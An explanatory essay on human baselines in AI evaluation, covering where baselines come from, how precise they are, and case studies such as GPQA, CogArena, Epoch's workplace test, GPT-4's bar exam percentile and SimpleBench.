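# Human baselines in AI evaluation: where they come from, how reliable they are, and how to report them

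## What a human baseline is and what a comparison with it assumes

A human baseline is a score or time that represents human performance on a test, which evaluators compare with an AI system's result. If practising doctors answer 72% of a set of diagnostic questions correctly and a model answers 80%, the 72% is the baseline. Researchers often measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because 80% could be easy for most people or more than anyone could manage. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons critical for judging which human tasks AI can automate and for informing policymakers about risk, because people already have some intuition about what humans can and cannot do. They also think many claims of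 "human-level" AI are misleading, because the verdict depends heavily on which people took the test and which tasks were on it.

### Figures that resemble a baseline

Several other numbers reported alongside AI scores, such as an exam's pass mark, can be mistaken for human baselines. An examining board sets the pass mark, say 60%, and can do so before anyone has taken the exam. A model that passes a licensing exam has met the board's requirement, but showing that it did better than the human candidates requires their results, which would be the baseline.

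A human-written answer key defines which answers count as correct, so it scores 100% by definition and doesn't show how well people perform. Another expert who answered the same questions without the key would miss some. A key also limits what a test can show about very strong systems. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines evaluators in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. This method would have worked for decades but failed by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favoured were no longer always the moves that won. Evaluators can still test chess programs by having them play one another, but most fields have no such contest. If radiologists' labels are the key, evaluators will mark an AI system wrong when it detects a cancer that no radiologist can yet see on the scan.

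The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has a reference of this sort. Each project comes with the original brief and the deliverable that a human freelancer produced for it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best AI success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Scale AI judged 45.6% of the failed submissions at launch to be below the professional standard a client would accept. One finished deliverable per project shows that a person could do the job, but not how often other freelancers would succeed with the same brief. The implied human score is 100% only because every project comes with a deliverable that a human finished.

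Agreement between annotators (how often two people give the same item the same label) is the easiest of these figures to misread. If two annotators each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time and err independently, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. A model that scores 85% exceeds that agreement figure but is less accurate than either annotator. Agreement can also be higher than accuracy, because two people who share a misconception give the same wrong answer.

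### Epoch AI's workplace test

An employer's standard is harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a test from its own staff's work. The project began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job to AI agents. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the attempt. He planned to pick tasks that people do regularly, grade the AI's attempts by judgement, and test again as models improved. The agents failed all of his tasks.

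A larger round followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks once each, with no human help and roughly the context a new hire would get. The tasks covered five areas, ranging from graphic design to planning research. The score was the share of items the output met on the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those submissions had a person made it. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged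 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

The employee standard is close to a human baseline because people wrote the rubric, which describes what a competent colleague delivers, and graded the work by hand. But the 100% is the score Epoch expects of its employees, and no employee's score has been measured. Employees might average 97% on these rubrics, or 85% in a bad week. The October round does include one piece of human work, a clean, simple chart by an Epoch designer shown next to Fable 5.1's cluttered one, but a single chart illustrates the difference without establishing a baseline. The test therefore supports the claim that none of these models does the work to the standard Epoch sets for its staff, which may be nearly all that matters to an employer deciding what to delegate. The models very likely also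 score below Epoch's employees, but nobody has measured this.

### Three origins

The provenance of a baseline is the record of who produced it, from which people, on which items and by what steps. Baselines broadly have three possible origins.

A *reused* baseline comes from an earlier study or existing exam data. For example, Romero and colleagues compare leading models' scores of 85–88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, with a score of about 70% for domain experts, which they took from another source.

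A *new* baseline is a human result that researchers measure for a particular evaluation. Epoch would have one if its employees did the same 11 tasks under the models' conditions and graders scored their work without knowing who had made it.

A *projected* baseline is estimated by extrapolation, modelling or expert judgement, without observing people on the test. One example is the expert score for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

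### The vocabulary of measurement

The *reference population* is the group that a human baseline is meant to represent, such as adults in general or practising virologists. Evaluators can almost never test the whole group, so they test a sample and treat its result as an estimate. The *protocol* is the set of conditions under which people take the test: instructions, time, tools, display, answer format, pay and scoring.

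*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If two Epoch graders marked the same report and one gave it 50% and the other 80%, the grading would be unreliable. *Validity* is how well a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. If a rubric rewarded neat formatting, two graders could agree exactly on the scores, but those scores would still be poor evidence of research skill.

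A *confidence interval* expresses how precisely a sample estimates a figure. If a group of experts gives 50 answers and 35 are right, the group scores 70%, but a different group from the same population would have scored somewhat differently. The usual rough margin for a 95% interval is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the proportion correct and $n$ the number of answers. Here the margin is about 13 points, so the interval runs from 57% to 83%. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. With 500 answers and the same score, the margin falls to about 4 points and the interval narrows to 66–74%.

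That formula assumes independent answers, and the assumption fails when a few people answer many questions each. Five experts with 100 questions each also produce 500 answers, but one unusually good expert affects 100 of them and raises the average. Statisticians correct for this by dividing $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ measures how much one person's answers resemble each other. With $m=100$ and a $\rho$ of only 0.05, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 84 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 60–80%, so a model that scored 78% is no longer clearly better than the experts.

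### "This model outperforms experts" as an argument

Suppose a paper reports that a model scored higher than a human baseline and concludes that the model outperforms experts. The step from the two numbers to that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The people tested represent the experts whom the claim names.
2. They and the model faced the same items.
3. They worked under comparable conditions.
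4. The human score is precise enough for the gap to mean something.
5. The test measures the capability that the claim names.

If the sample does not represent the stated population, the comparison applies only to the people tested. The model has outperformed the nine graduate students who took the test, but we don't know how it would compare with practising specialists. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often settle for whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. The choice of reference group can also determine whether a model meets the baseline. In the November test at Epoch, two Claude models missed the employee standard but reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

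Even with a perfect sample, the claim that a model beats experts is ambiguous, because beating the average expert is much easier than beating the best. Epoch's benchmark on the strategy video game Slay the Spire compares models with top players. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of runs, while Mantell and Stewart give an estimate of 85% for top human players. The model might well beat a baseline drawn from ordinary players.

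A difference in items is more serious, because the gap between the scores may then reflect only a gap in difficulty. If people answered a random 100 of 1,000 questions, their score is less precise but still comparable with the model's, whereas a score on the 100 questions that were easiest to explain is not. Evaluators can often fix this afterwards by rescoring the model on the questions that people saw. That no longer works once a benchmark has changed, since, as Romero and colleagues note, a baseline on an old test is not much use after its makers replace the test with a harder one. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which tries to place human expertise on a scale built from AI benchmarks, runs into the same obstacle because human data are sparse and inconsistent across levels of difficulty.

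Humans and models can be compared under different conditions, as long as no difference gives one side an advantage that the claim leaves out. Models read much faster than people, for example, but nobody would slow a model down to match. If a model with web search beats experts who worked from memory, the result applies to the model *with search*, and the experts might have won with the same tool. Epoch's test has a mismatch that puts the models at a disadvantage, because the models had one attempt and no help, whereas an employee whose draft falls short can revise it. This makes it a fair test of whether Epoch can hand over a task with no further involvement, but a less fair test of whether a model's first draft is worse than a person's.

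If the human score is imprecise, the claim that a model outperforms experts is unsupported, though it may still be true. Suppose the experts' interval runs from 57% to 83% and the model scored 78%. These results are consistent with the model being well ahead of experts or slightly behind them. Testing more baseliners (the people whose scores are used to compute the baseline) could show which is true. Until then, reporting "no difference" would be as much of a mistake as reporting that the model did better. The model's score is also uncertain, so a careful comparison gives an interval for the difference between the two scores.

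The premise about capability is usually the hardest to check, and it can fail while the other four hold. In that case, the model did beat the experts on the test, but the result doesn't support a claim about the skill the test is said to measure. Romero and colleagues give the example of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. Early tests suggested that language models were near human level, but follow-up work found the apparent ability brittle. Epoch checked this premise directly with Slay the Spire. The game is almost a decade old, so models might have won by using what they had read about it. Epoch therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the result makes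 it unlikely that prior knowledge fully explains the models' performance.

A comparison is also less valid when models and the best humans both get perfect scores on an exam, because the tie is weak evidence that they are equally able. Manheim observes that such an exam can no longer distinguish a model that is slightly better than people from one that is far better.

Claims that AI still falls short of people depend on the same five premises but tend to get less scrutiny. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October set because Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what remains difficult, but it means that the 65% average describes tasks models had not yet mastered and is not the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as a measure of progress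 towards automation, partly because the models may have earned their points on the easier rubric items.

### Why origin and quality are separate questions

A baseline's quality as evidence depends on how well it supports the five premises for a particular claim. Knowing which of the three origins a baseline has isn't enough to rank it, with new baselines at the top and projected ones at the bottom, because origin is only how the number was produced.

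A team that wants to compare a model's mathematics with that of 15-year-olds could reuse results from PISA 2009, an international school assessment with stratified samples, official documentation of who was tested, and published success rates for individual questions. Or it could spend an afternoon testing eight teenagers, the children of colleagues. The PISA results are older, but they represent the population far better and give far more precise estimates. Still, models may have seen the released questions in training, and pupils may have changed since 2009. PISA also underrepresents the world's variation in schooling, according to Romero and colleagues, so it can't support a claim about "humans" in general. The team can investigate each of these problems, but it can do very little with the results of eight children from similar homes.

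A baseline's origin can change from new to reused while the measurement behind it stays the same. An expert score is a new baseline when researchers publish it for their own benchmark, and a reused one when another laboratory later compares its own model with it. The score may not fit the second comparison as well, because the second laboratory may have dropped faulty questions, allowed its model tools that the experts lacked, or made a broader claim than the original sample can support.

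## Baselines reused from published studies

A team that reuses a published human result does not have to recruit and test people itself. How far it can trust the result depends largely on how much of the original study is still available. The team can recompute the baseline for the items and conditions it cares about if it has every participant's answers. If it has only the averages printed in a paper, it has to make assumptions to convert them to fit its own test. If it has only a single percentage from an abstract or a leaderboard, it can do little except copy it.

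*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documents the sources of its human baselines unusually well. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has AI agents take ten psychology experiments through an ordinary web browser, on the same kind of screens that online volunteers see. It compares the agents' accuracy with 31 human baselines. The team computed 24 of these from data released by the original researchers, derived 3 from statistics in a published paper, set 2 from the design of its own task, and simply chose the last 2. Earlier versions of the benchmark used the team's own estimates for all the baselines. The team has not yet collected human data on its own versions of the tasks, so 27 of the baselines describe people who took a different test, and the other 4 are not based on human data.

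### Recomputing from participants' data

Raw data is useful mainly because it lets a team select the participants whose test most resembled its own. In one CogArena task, agents classify emails as phishing or legitimate. Half the emails are phishing, and agents get feedback after each answer. The source study had 296 participants in several conditions, and Fernandez and colleagues used only the 99 who had that mix and that feedback. For a memory task in which people learn pairs of items, they kept the 29 of 116 participants who had studied lists of the matching length. Selecting participants this way makes the baseline less precise, since keeping a quarter of the sample doubles the margin of error.

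Raw data also help when a benchmark is shorter than the original test, because human scores vary more on a shorter test. In the source study for that memory task, people saw about 28 pairs at each level of similarity between the paired items. CogArena has 16 pairs, or around four per level. If someone remembers 70% of pairs, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points over 28 pairs and 23 over four. An agent with average memory could therefore look far better or worse than people if the human spread comes from the longer test. With the raw data, a team can draw four answers at random from each participant and recompute the spread, which they can't do from a published average and standard deviation.

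Human data from a published study can serve as a baseline for later evaluations that the researchers never planned. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2025) released attempts by more than 1,700 people at the 800 public puzzles of ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Anyone who tests a model on 100 of those puzzles can look up how people did on the same 100.

But recomputing can't change what the participants did. For a task about judging the direction of moving dots, Fernandez and colleagues matched the difficulty levels to the human data but could not reproduce the original equipment or viewing distance. Their provenance labels also apply to whole tasks, which hides some exceptions. Two tasks labelled as raw data each include a target that the team chose itself for how often people run out of time (2% and 5%). The team switched off the deadlines for agents, so no agent could run out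 of time, and every agent therefore counts as better than the average person at answering promptly, although nobody measured this.

### Converting published statistics

The three derived baselines are for a visual memory task. An agent studies 50 images, then sees 100 one at a time, half of them old, and calls each one old or new. The *hit rate* is the share of old images it calls old, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of new images it calls old.

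The human figures come from Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. They showed 14 people photographs of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. People chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. There is no public archive of individual answers.

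The 92.5% can't be used as a hit rate, because choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one. A person who barely remembers the old picture can still choose correctly if they are sure the other one is new. The figure can be converted to a hit rate with signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements. The model assumes that each picture feels familiar to some degree, and that familiarity follows a bell curve for old pictures and another for new ones. The average for old pictures is $d'$ standard deviations higher than the average for new ones, so $d'$ measures how well the person can tell them apart.

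In a forced choice, the person picks whichever picture feels more familiar. The difference between two such feelings has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the proportion correct is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a proportion, and $z$ is its inverse. For $p=0.925$, $z$ is 1.44 and $d'$ is 2.04.

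When pictures come one at a time, the person also needs a cutoff for how familiar a picture must feel before they call it old. Fernandez and colleagues assume an unbiased cutoff, halfway between the two curves. The hit rate is then $\Phi(d'/2)=\Phi(1.02)\approx 0.85$ and the false-alarm rate is about 0.15. They give this second step in the paper, but the first is in a file in the code repository, so the $\sqrt{2}$ above is the textbook relation and can't be confirmed from the paper. They also don't specify which of the three conditions the accuracy came from. Either of the two harder conditions would give a hit rate of about 0.79.

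An earlier experiment provides a check on both steps. In *Massive memory revisited*, Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015) gave 28 people both kinds of test after a single study session. With new kinds of object, participants scored 88% in the forced choice, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.66. In the old/new test, they had a hit rate of 60.4% and a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.64. The two values are nearly equal, so the first step works very well here. The second step assumes an unbiased cutoff, which would have produced 80% hits and 20% false alarms, but participants were much more reluctant than that to call a picture old.

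Cunningham and colleagues are more pessimistic. Scores for similar-looking pictures fell further in the old/new test, and they take this as a sign that the two formats draw on different kinds of memory. Yet their published averages imply that $d'$ was nearly the same in both formats for these pictures too. When the new picture showed another example of the same object, $d'$ was roughly 0.93 in the old/new test and 0.95 in the forced choice. When it showed the same object in another state, the values were 0.90 and 0.87. The main problem in converting between formats seems to be the cutoff people use for calling a picture old, and readers can't tell where people set it if a paper reports only forced-choice accuracy.

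### How an error in the baseline reaches the score

CogArena turns each accuracy measurement into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $x$ is the agent's result, $\mu$ the human mean and $\sigma$ the human standard deviation. An agent that matches the average person gets 0.5. Suppose an agent has a hit rate of 0.90 and $\sigma$ is 0.05. With a baseline of 0.85 the agent is one standard deviation above people and scores 0.84. With a baseline of 0.92, roughly what a team would use if it copied the forced-choice result without converting it, the same agent scores 0.34. A seven-point error in the baseline has moved the agent from clearly above the average person to clearly below.

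Errors in $\sigma$ can distort scores just as much. Brady and colleagues report a standard error of 1.6 points for the group's mean. The standard deviation between individuals is $\sqrt{14}$ times as large, or about 6 points. An agent five points above the mean should score 0.80, but someone who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would give it 0.999.

Because of the assumption about the cutoff, an agent can behave just like people without either of its scores reflecting that. If an agent answered exactly as the participants in the 2015 experiment did and was scored against the unbiased rates for that experiment with $\sigma$ at 0.05, it would get almost 0 for hits and 0.99 for false alarms. Averaging the two scores hides the problem.

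The exact baseline matters little for the four inexpensive models that Fernandez and colleagues tested most thoroughly. They did not recognise old images at better than chance in any of the 25 sessions that could test it, so any plausible baseline would put them well below people. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 99.1 out of 100 on this task in its only session. Given the benchmark's weights and the model's full marks elsewhere, its accuracy score must have been about 0.97. The human baseline came from 14 participants trying to remember 2,500 photographs, while the model had to remember 50 generated patterns. The score therefore doesn't show that the model remembers pictures better than 97% of people do, though a reader could easily take it that way.

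Fernandez and colleagues think their patterns are probably easier to tell apart than photographs, which would make this baseline too lenient. The much shorter list supports this view. But Brady and colleagues suggest that their participants did so well partly because the objects were all of different kinds and interfered little with one another in memory. CogArena's patterns lack that advantage because they recombine the same shapes and colours. The baseline may well be too lenient, but only human data on the new task can establish whether it is.

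### Why the direction of an effect transfers better than its size

CogArena also checks whether agents show patterns that psychologists reliably find in people, such as greater accuracy when more of the dots move in the same direction. These checks use only the direction of an effect, which Fernandez and colleagues argue is far less likely than its size to change when a task is implemented differently.

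The two picture-memory experiments show this. In both, people did best against new kinds of object, and the two harder conditions were too close to separate. But the drop in accuracy from the easiest condition to the middle one was 5 points in 2008 and 13 points in 2015, even though the later participants had far fewer pictures to remember. Differences in participants, instructions or pictures tend to raise or lower all the conditions together, so their order usually stays the same. The gap between them stays the same only if every condition shifts by the same amount, which is unlikely when some scores are already close to 100%.

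The direction of a published effect can still fail to transfer when a new version of the task removes whatever caused the effect. People usually recall the last items on a list well, but a short distracting task before recall removes this advantage. CogArena's memory task includes a five-second distraction, so the team rightly does not expect agents to show the effect. In the moving-dots task, agents saw only single screenshots, which contain no motion, so we can't tell from their failure to respond how they would handle motion. A short test can also miss a real effect. People spare law-abiding pedestrians over law-breaking ones in 68% of the relevant moral dilemmas, and reliably detecting a preference of that size takes about fifty trials, while CogArena has only six.

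The direction of an effect can show that the same trials are hard for an agent and for people, but not that the agent is as accurate as people.

### Copying a headline number

The GPQA benchmark shows that a single set of questions can have more than one expert score. Its makers paid specialists to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then had other people try to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment. Skilled non-experts got 34%, despite unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average. The adjustment discounts clear mistakes that the experts made and later recognised. The paper gives the right figure but wrongly describes the adjustment as discounting questions that the experts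 found to be flawed.

Most model developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most non-experts got it wrong and either both expert validators answered it correctly, or one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. On this subset, the validators scored 81.2% and the non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The non-experts scored so low because the questions were selected partly for their wrong answers. The same selection process inflates the experts' score, so a new group of equally good experts should score lower.

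OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presents o1 as the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. After the original validation, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored 69.7%. o1 scored 77.3%, which beat these new experts but not the original validators. The new experts' score is the fairer baseline because they had no part in choosing the questions. However, the announcement gives neither the number of experts nor their scores by subject. o1 scored 93% in physics but only 65% in chemistry, so chemists might have outscored it in their own field.

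The choice between the two baselines also affects how many later models compare with experts. Of the 138 entries in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results, 31 fall between 69.7% and 81.2%, so whether they score above or below experts depends on which figure a developer copies. By September 2026 the top score was 95.45%, above both baselines, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

Papers that repeat a published baseline tend to leave out its source. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) compares GPT-4's score of 39% at GPQA's release in 2023 with "the expert baseline of 70%", but gives no source for the 70%. It is probably the recruits' 69.7%, rounded. If so, nobody had measured it yet when GPT-4 got its score.

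Leaderboards make this worse by putting different kinds of human score in the same column. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, lists humans at 100%, while the benchmark's technical paper implies about 53%. The post traces the 98% listed for the original ARC to one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* instead attributes a 98% on the original ARC to a panel, with a rule about how many members had to succeed. Under such a rule, a panel can approach 100% while its average member solves about half the tasks, so readers need to know which description is right before using the 98%.

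### Pooling published baselines

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which produced the *Rosetta Stone* mapping, used human scores from the literature to place groups of people on the same capability scale as AI systems. The statistical model behind the scale predicts a system's score on a benchmark from the system's capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and the Lab entered each group of people as if it were an AI system. On technical and scientific tests, estimated capability was 0.55 for average people, 1.54 for skilled people from other fields, 2.54 for domain experts and 4.53 for top performers. GPT-5, the strongest system in the data, was at 2.81. The Lab concluded that AI had passed domain experts in May 2025 and would reach top performers around October 2027.

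Most of these groups have only two to four data points. The Lab's table lists three for domain experts. Two are GPQA Diamond scores, 81.2% and 69.7%, and the third is an estimate by the makers of MMLU. The date on which AI passed "domain experts" therefore depends on two conflicting baselines for one science test and an unmeasured estimate. One of the two entries for committees of experts is an agreement rate on a finance benchmark, not a score.

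The top performers are a leading player on a geography benchmark and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had already reported 94.8% for o1 on MATH as a whole in 2024, so the geography player probably puts this group so far ahead. The forecast has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but the Lab notes that this excludes uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. The excluded uncertainty is most of the total, because the estimate rests on two people.

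These results also leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people and were hard for AI. When the Policy Lab put them back, average people ranked above domain experts. The model measures difficulty by how poorly AI systems score, so doing well on everyday reasoning raises people's ranking a great deal. Average people had taken those tests, while experts, who would surely have done well on them, mostly had not.

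The Lab then tried filling in missing scores, assigning 100% to skilled generalists and experts wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups moved back above average people, who still ranked too high, probably because they have no scores on the hardest tests. The Lab describes the filler scores as rough and uses them only to see how fuller data might change the results. That use is reasonable, but the filler scores aren't evidence that experts are more capable, because a score of 100% can only raise a group's estimate.

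Pooling also hides differences in how studies combined people's answers. The 95.6% for HellaSwag, a common-sense test, is the accuracy of a majority vote among five crowd workers. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and err independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. The Lab labels such scores as coming from committees, but a team that copied only the percentage would greatly overstate what one person can do.

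### How the comparison group changed GPT-4's bar exam result

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the 10% figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matches charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Martínez kept GPT-4's score as reported and compared it with other groups:

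| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The same score of 298 puts GPT-4 near the top of one group and slightly below the middle of another. July or first-time candidates are the natural comparison for a claim about "test takers", while candidates who passed are the better comparison for a claim about lawyers. GPT-4's essays were weak compared with those of the candidates who passed.

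The last two rows are themselves conversions from summary statistics. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. For those who passed, his abstract gives the 48th percentile and the body of the paper gives the 45th. The 45th fits his other numbers. About 31% of first-time candidates score below the usual pass mark and 62% score below GPT-4, so the share of passers below GPT-4 is $(62-31)/(100-31)$, or 45%. His table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so he may have rounded GPT-4's score up when he wrote the abstract.

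The researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their paper had mainly compared GPT-4 with the average candidate and mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration". Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same result, 75.6% correct against their 75.7%. He had less confidence in the essay marks, because the researchers had graded GPT-4's essays themselves, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. If those marks were too generous, all four essay percentiles are too high.

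## Baselines measured in new experiments

A team that tests its own participants can match the people, items and conditions to the claim it wants to make, so it avoids most of the conversions that reused data require. But it has to decide whom the baseline represents, how to recruit and screen participants, how many to test, who answers which items, whose answers to exclude, and how to combine the rest into one number. Any of these decisions, or testing conditions such as time limits and answer format, can change the baseline by more than the gap between the model and the people.

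### Choosing the reference population

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a standard reference population for tests of general intelligence. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They chose this group because real-world tasks draw on abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools.

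The education requirement leaves out many of the world's adults, so this baseline will probably be higher than one for adults in general. A system that scores below it could still outperform the average adult.

For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. One of their examples is a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail.

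Claims about very high percentiles need large samples. Suppose a system outperforms all $n$ people in a random sample. If 1% of the population were better than the system, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 300. With a sample of 100, about 3% of the population could still be better than the system.

### Recruitment and screening

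The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, recruits members of the public and tests them in person. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but the foundation did not try to match any population. About ten people played each game, and the foundation calls them a "small uncontrolled panel". People who can attend a session in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday probably differ from adults in general.

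The foundation had some reason to think a lopsided sample might not matter much. In an earlier study of 407 people, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so overrepresenting people with particular backgrounds may have little effect on scores. But everyone in that study had chosen to spend an hour and a half on puzzles, so it can't show how well people who would never sign up would do.

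*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of skill at choosing and interpreting machine-learning experiments. Its baseline required specialists, so Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before the test, they paid each expert to spend 4–16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review. This unusually thorough preparation makes the baseline harder to beat. An AI coder carried out the experiments that the experts or models proposed, so programming skill played little part. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model, so another 24 expert attempts would have cost roughly $220,000.

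Screening can unintentionally change the population a baseline represents. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a team uses a very similar test to keep only the better half of its applicants. Their average score will be about 8 points higher than the average for all applicants. That's the right baseline for people who would pass the screening test, but it overstates how well everyone else would do.

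### How precise nine people can be

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Many are trick questions, and none require specialist knowledge. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine participants. When the benchmark was new, the SimpleBench team reported that people outperformed all 13 models it had tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. Later, the model closest to the human baseline was Claude Fable, at 81.9%.

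The *standard error* of an average is the typical distance between the average of a sample and that of the population. For $n$ randomly chosen people whose scores have a standard deviation of $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. If we assume a spread of 10 points for SimpleBench, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{9}$, or 3.3 points, and the 95% interval is

$$83.7 \pm 2.31\times\frac{10}{\sqrt{9}}\;\approx\;83.7\pm 7.7.$$

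The multiplier is 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96 because nine people give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from about 76% to 91% and contains Claude Fable's 81.9%, so nine participants were too few to show that people were better than Fable. They were enough to show that people were better than o1-preview, which scored 42 points lower. The team would have needed about 120 participants to detect a difference of only 1.8 points between people and a model, even if the model's score were exact.

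The SimpleBench team has since struck out its claim that people outperform every model. Presumably a newer model has passed the human baseline of 83.7%, but the evidence had already stopped supporting the claim when the best models reached the upper 70s.

### Who answers which questions

The nine participants answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. According to a third-party summary on Tabbit, they answered 25 random questions each, which would make 225 answers, or about one per question.

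It may seem careless to have only one person answer each question, but for estimating an average it's a good design. A baseline varies with the people a team happens to recruit and also with the questions it happens to ask. If $n$ people give $N$ answers in total to $k$ different questions, and the answers are spread evenly, then

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{N},$$

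where $\sigma_P$ is the spread in people's ability, $\sigma_Q$ the spread in the questions' difficulty, and $\sigma_E$ everything else, such as lucky guesses and lapses of attention. Plausible values for a test like SimpleBench are 7, 20 and 30 points. They imply that individual scores on 25 questions have a standard deviation of about 10 points, as assumed above.

With nine people and 225 different questions, the standard error is 3.3 points. If all nine had answered the same 25 questions, it would be 5.0 points. Testing 90 people on those 25 questions would lower it only to 4.1, because adding people doesn't reduce the error from happening to choose an unusually easy or hard set of questions.

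The question term matters when the claim is about a type of question in general, but drops out if the claim covers only the 25 questions on the test. It partly cancels when people are compared with a model that answered the same questions, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. The cancellation is weak on tests like ARC, whose designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

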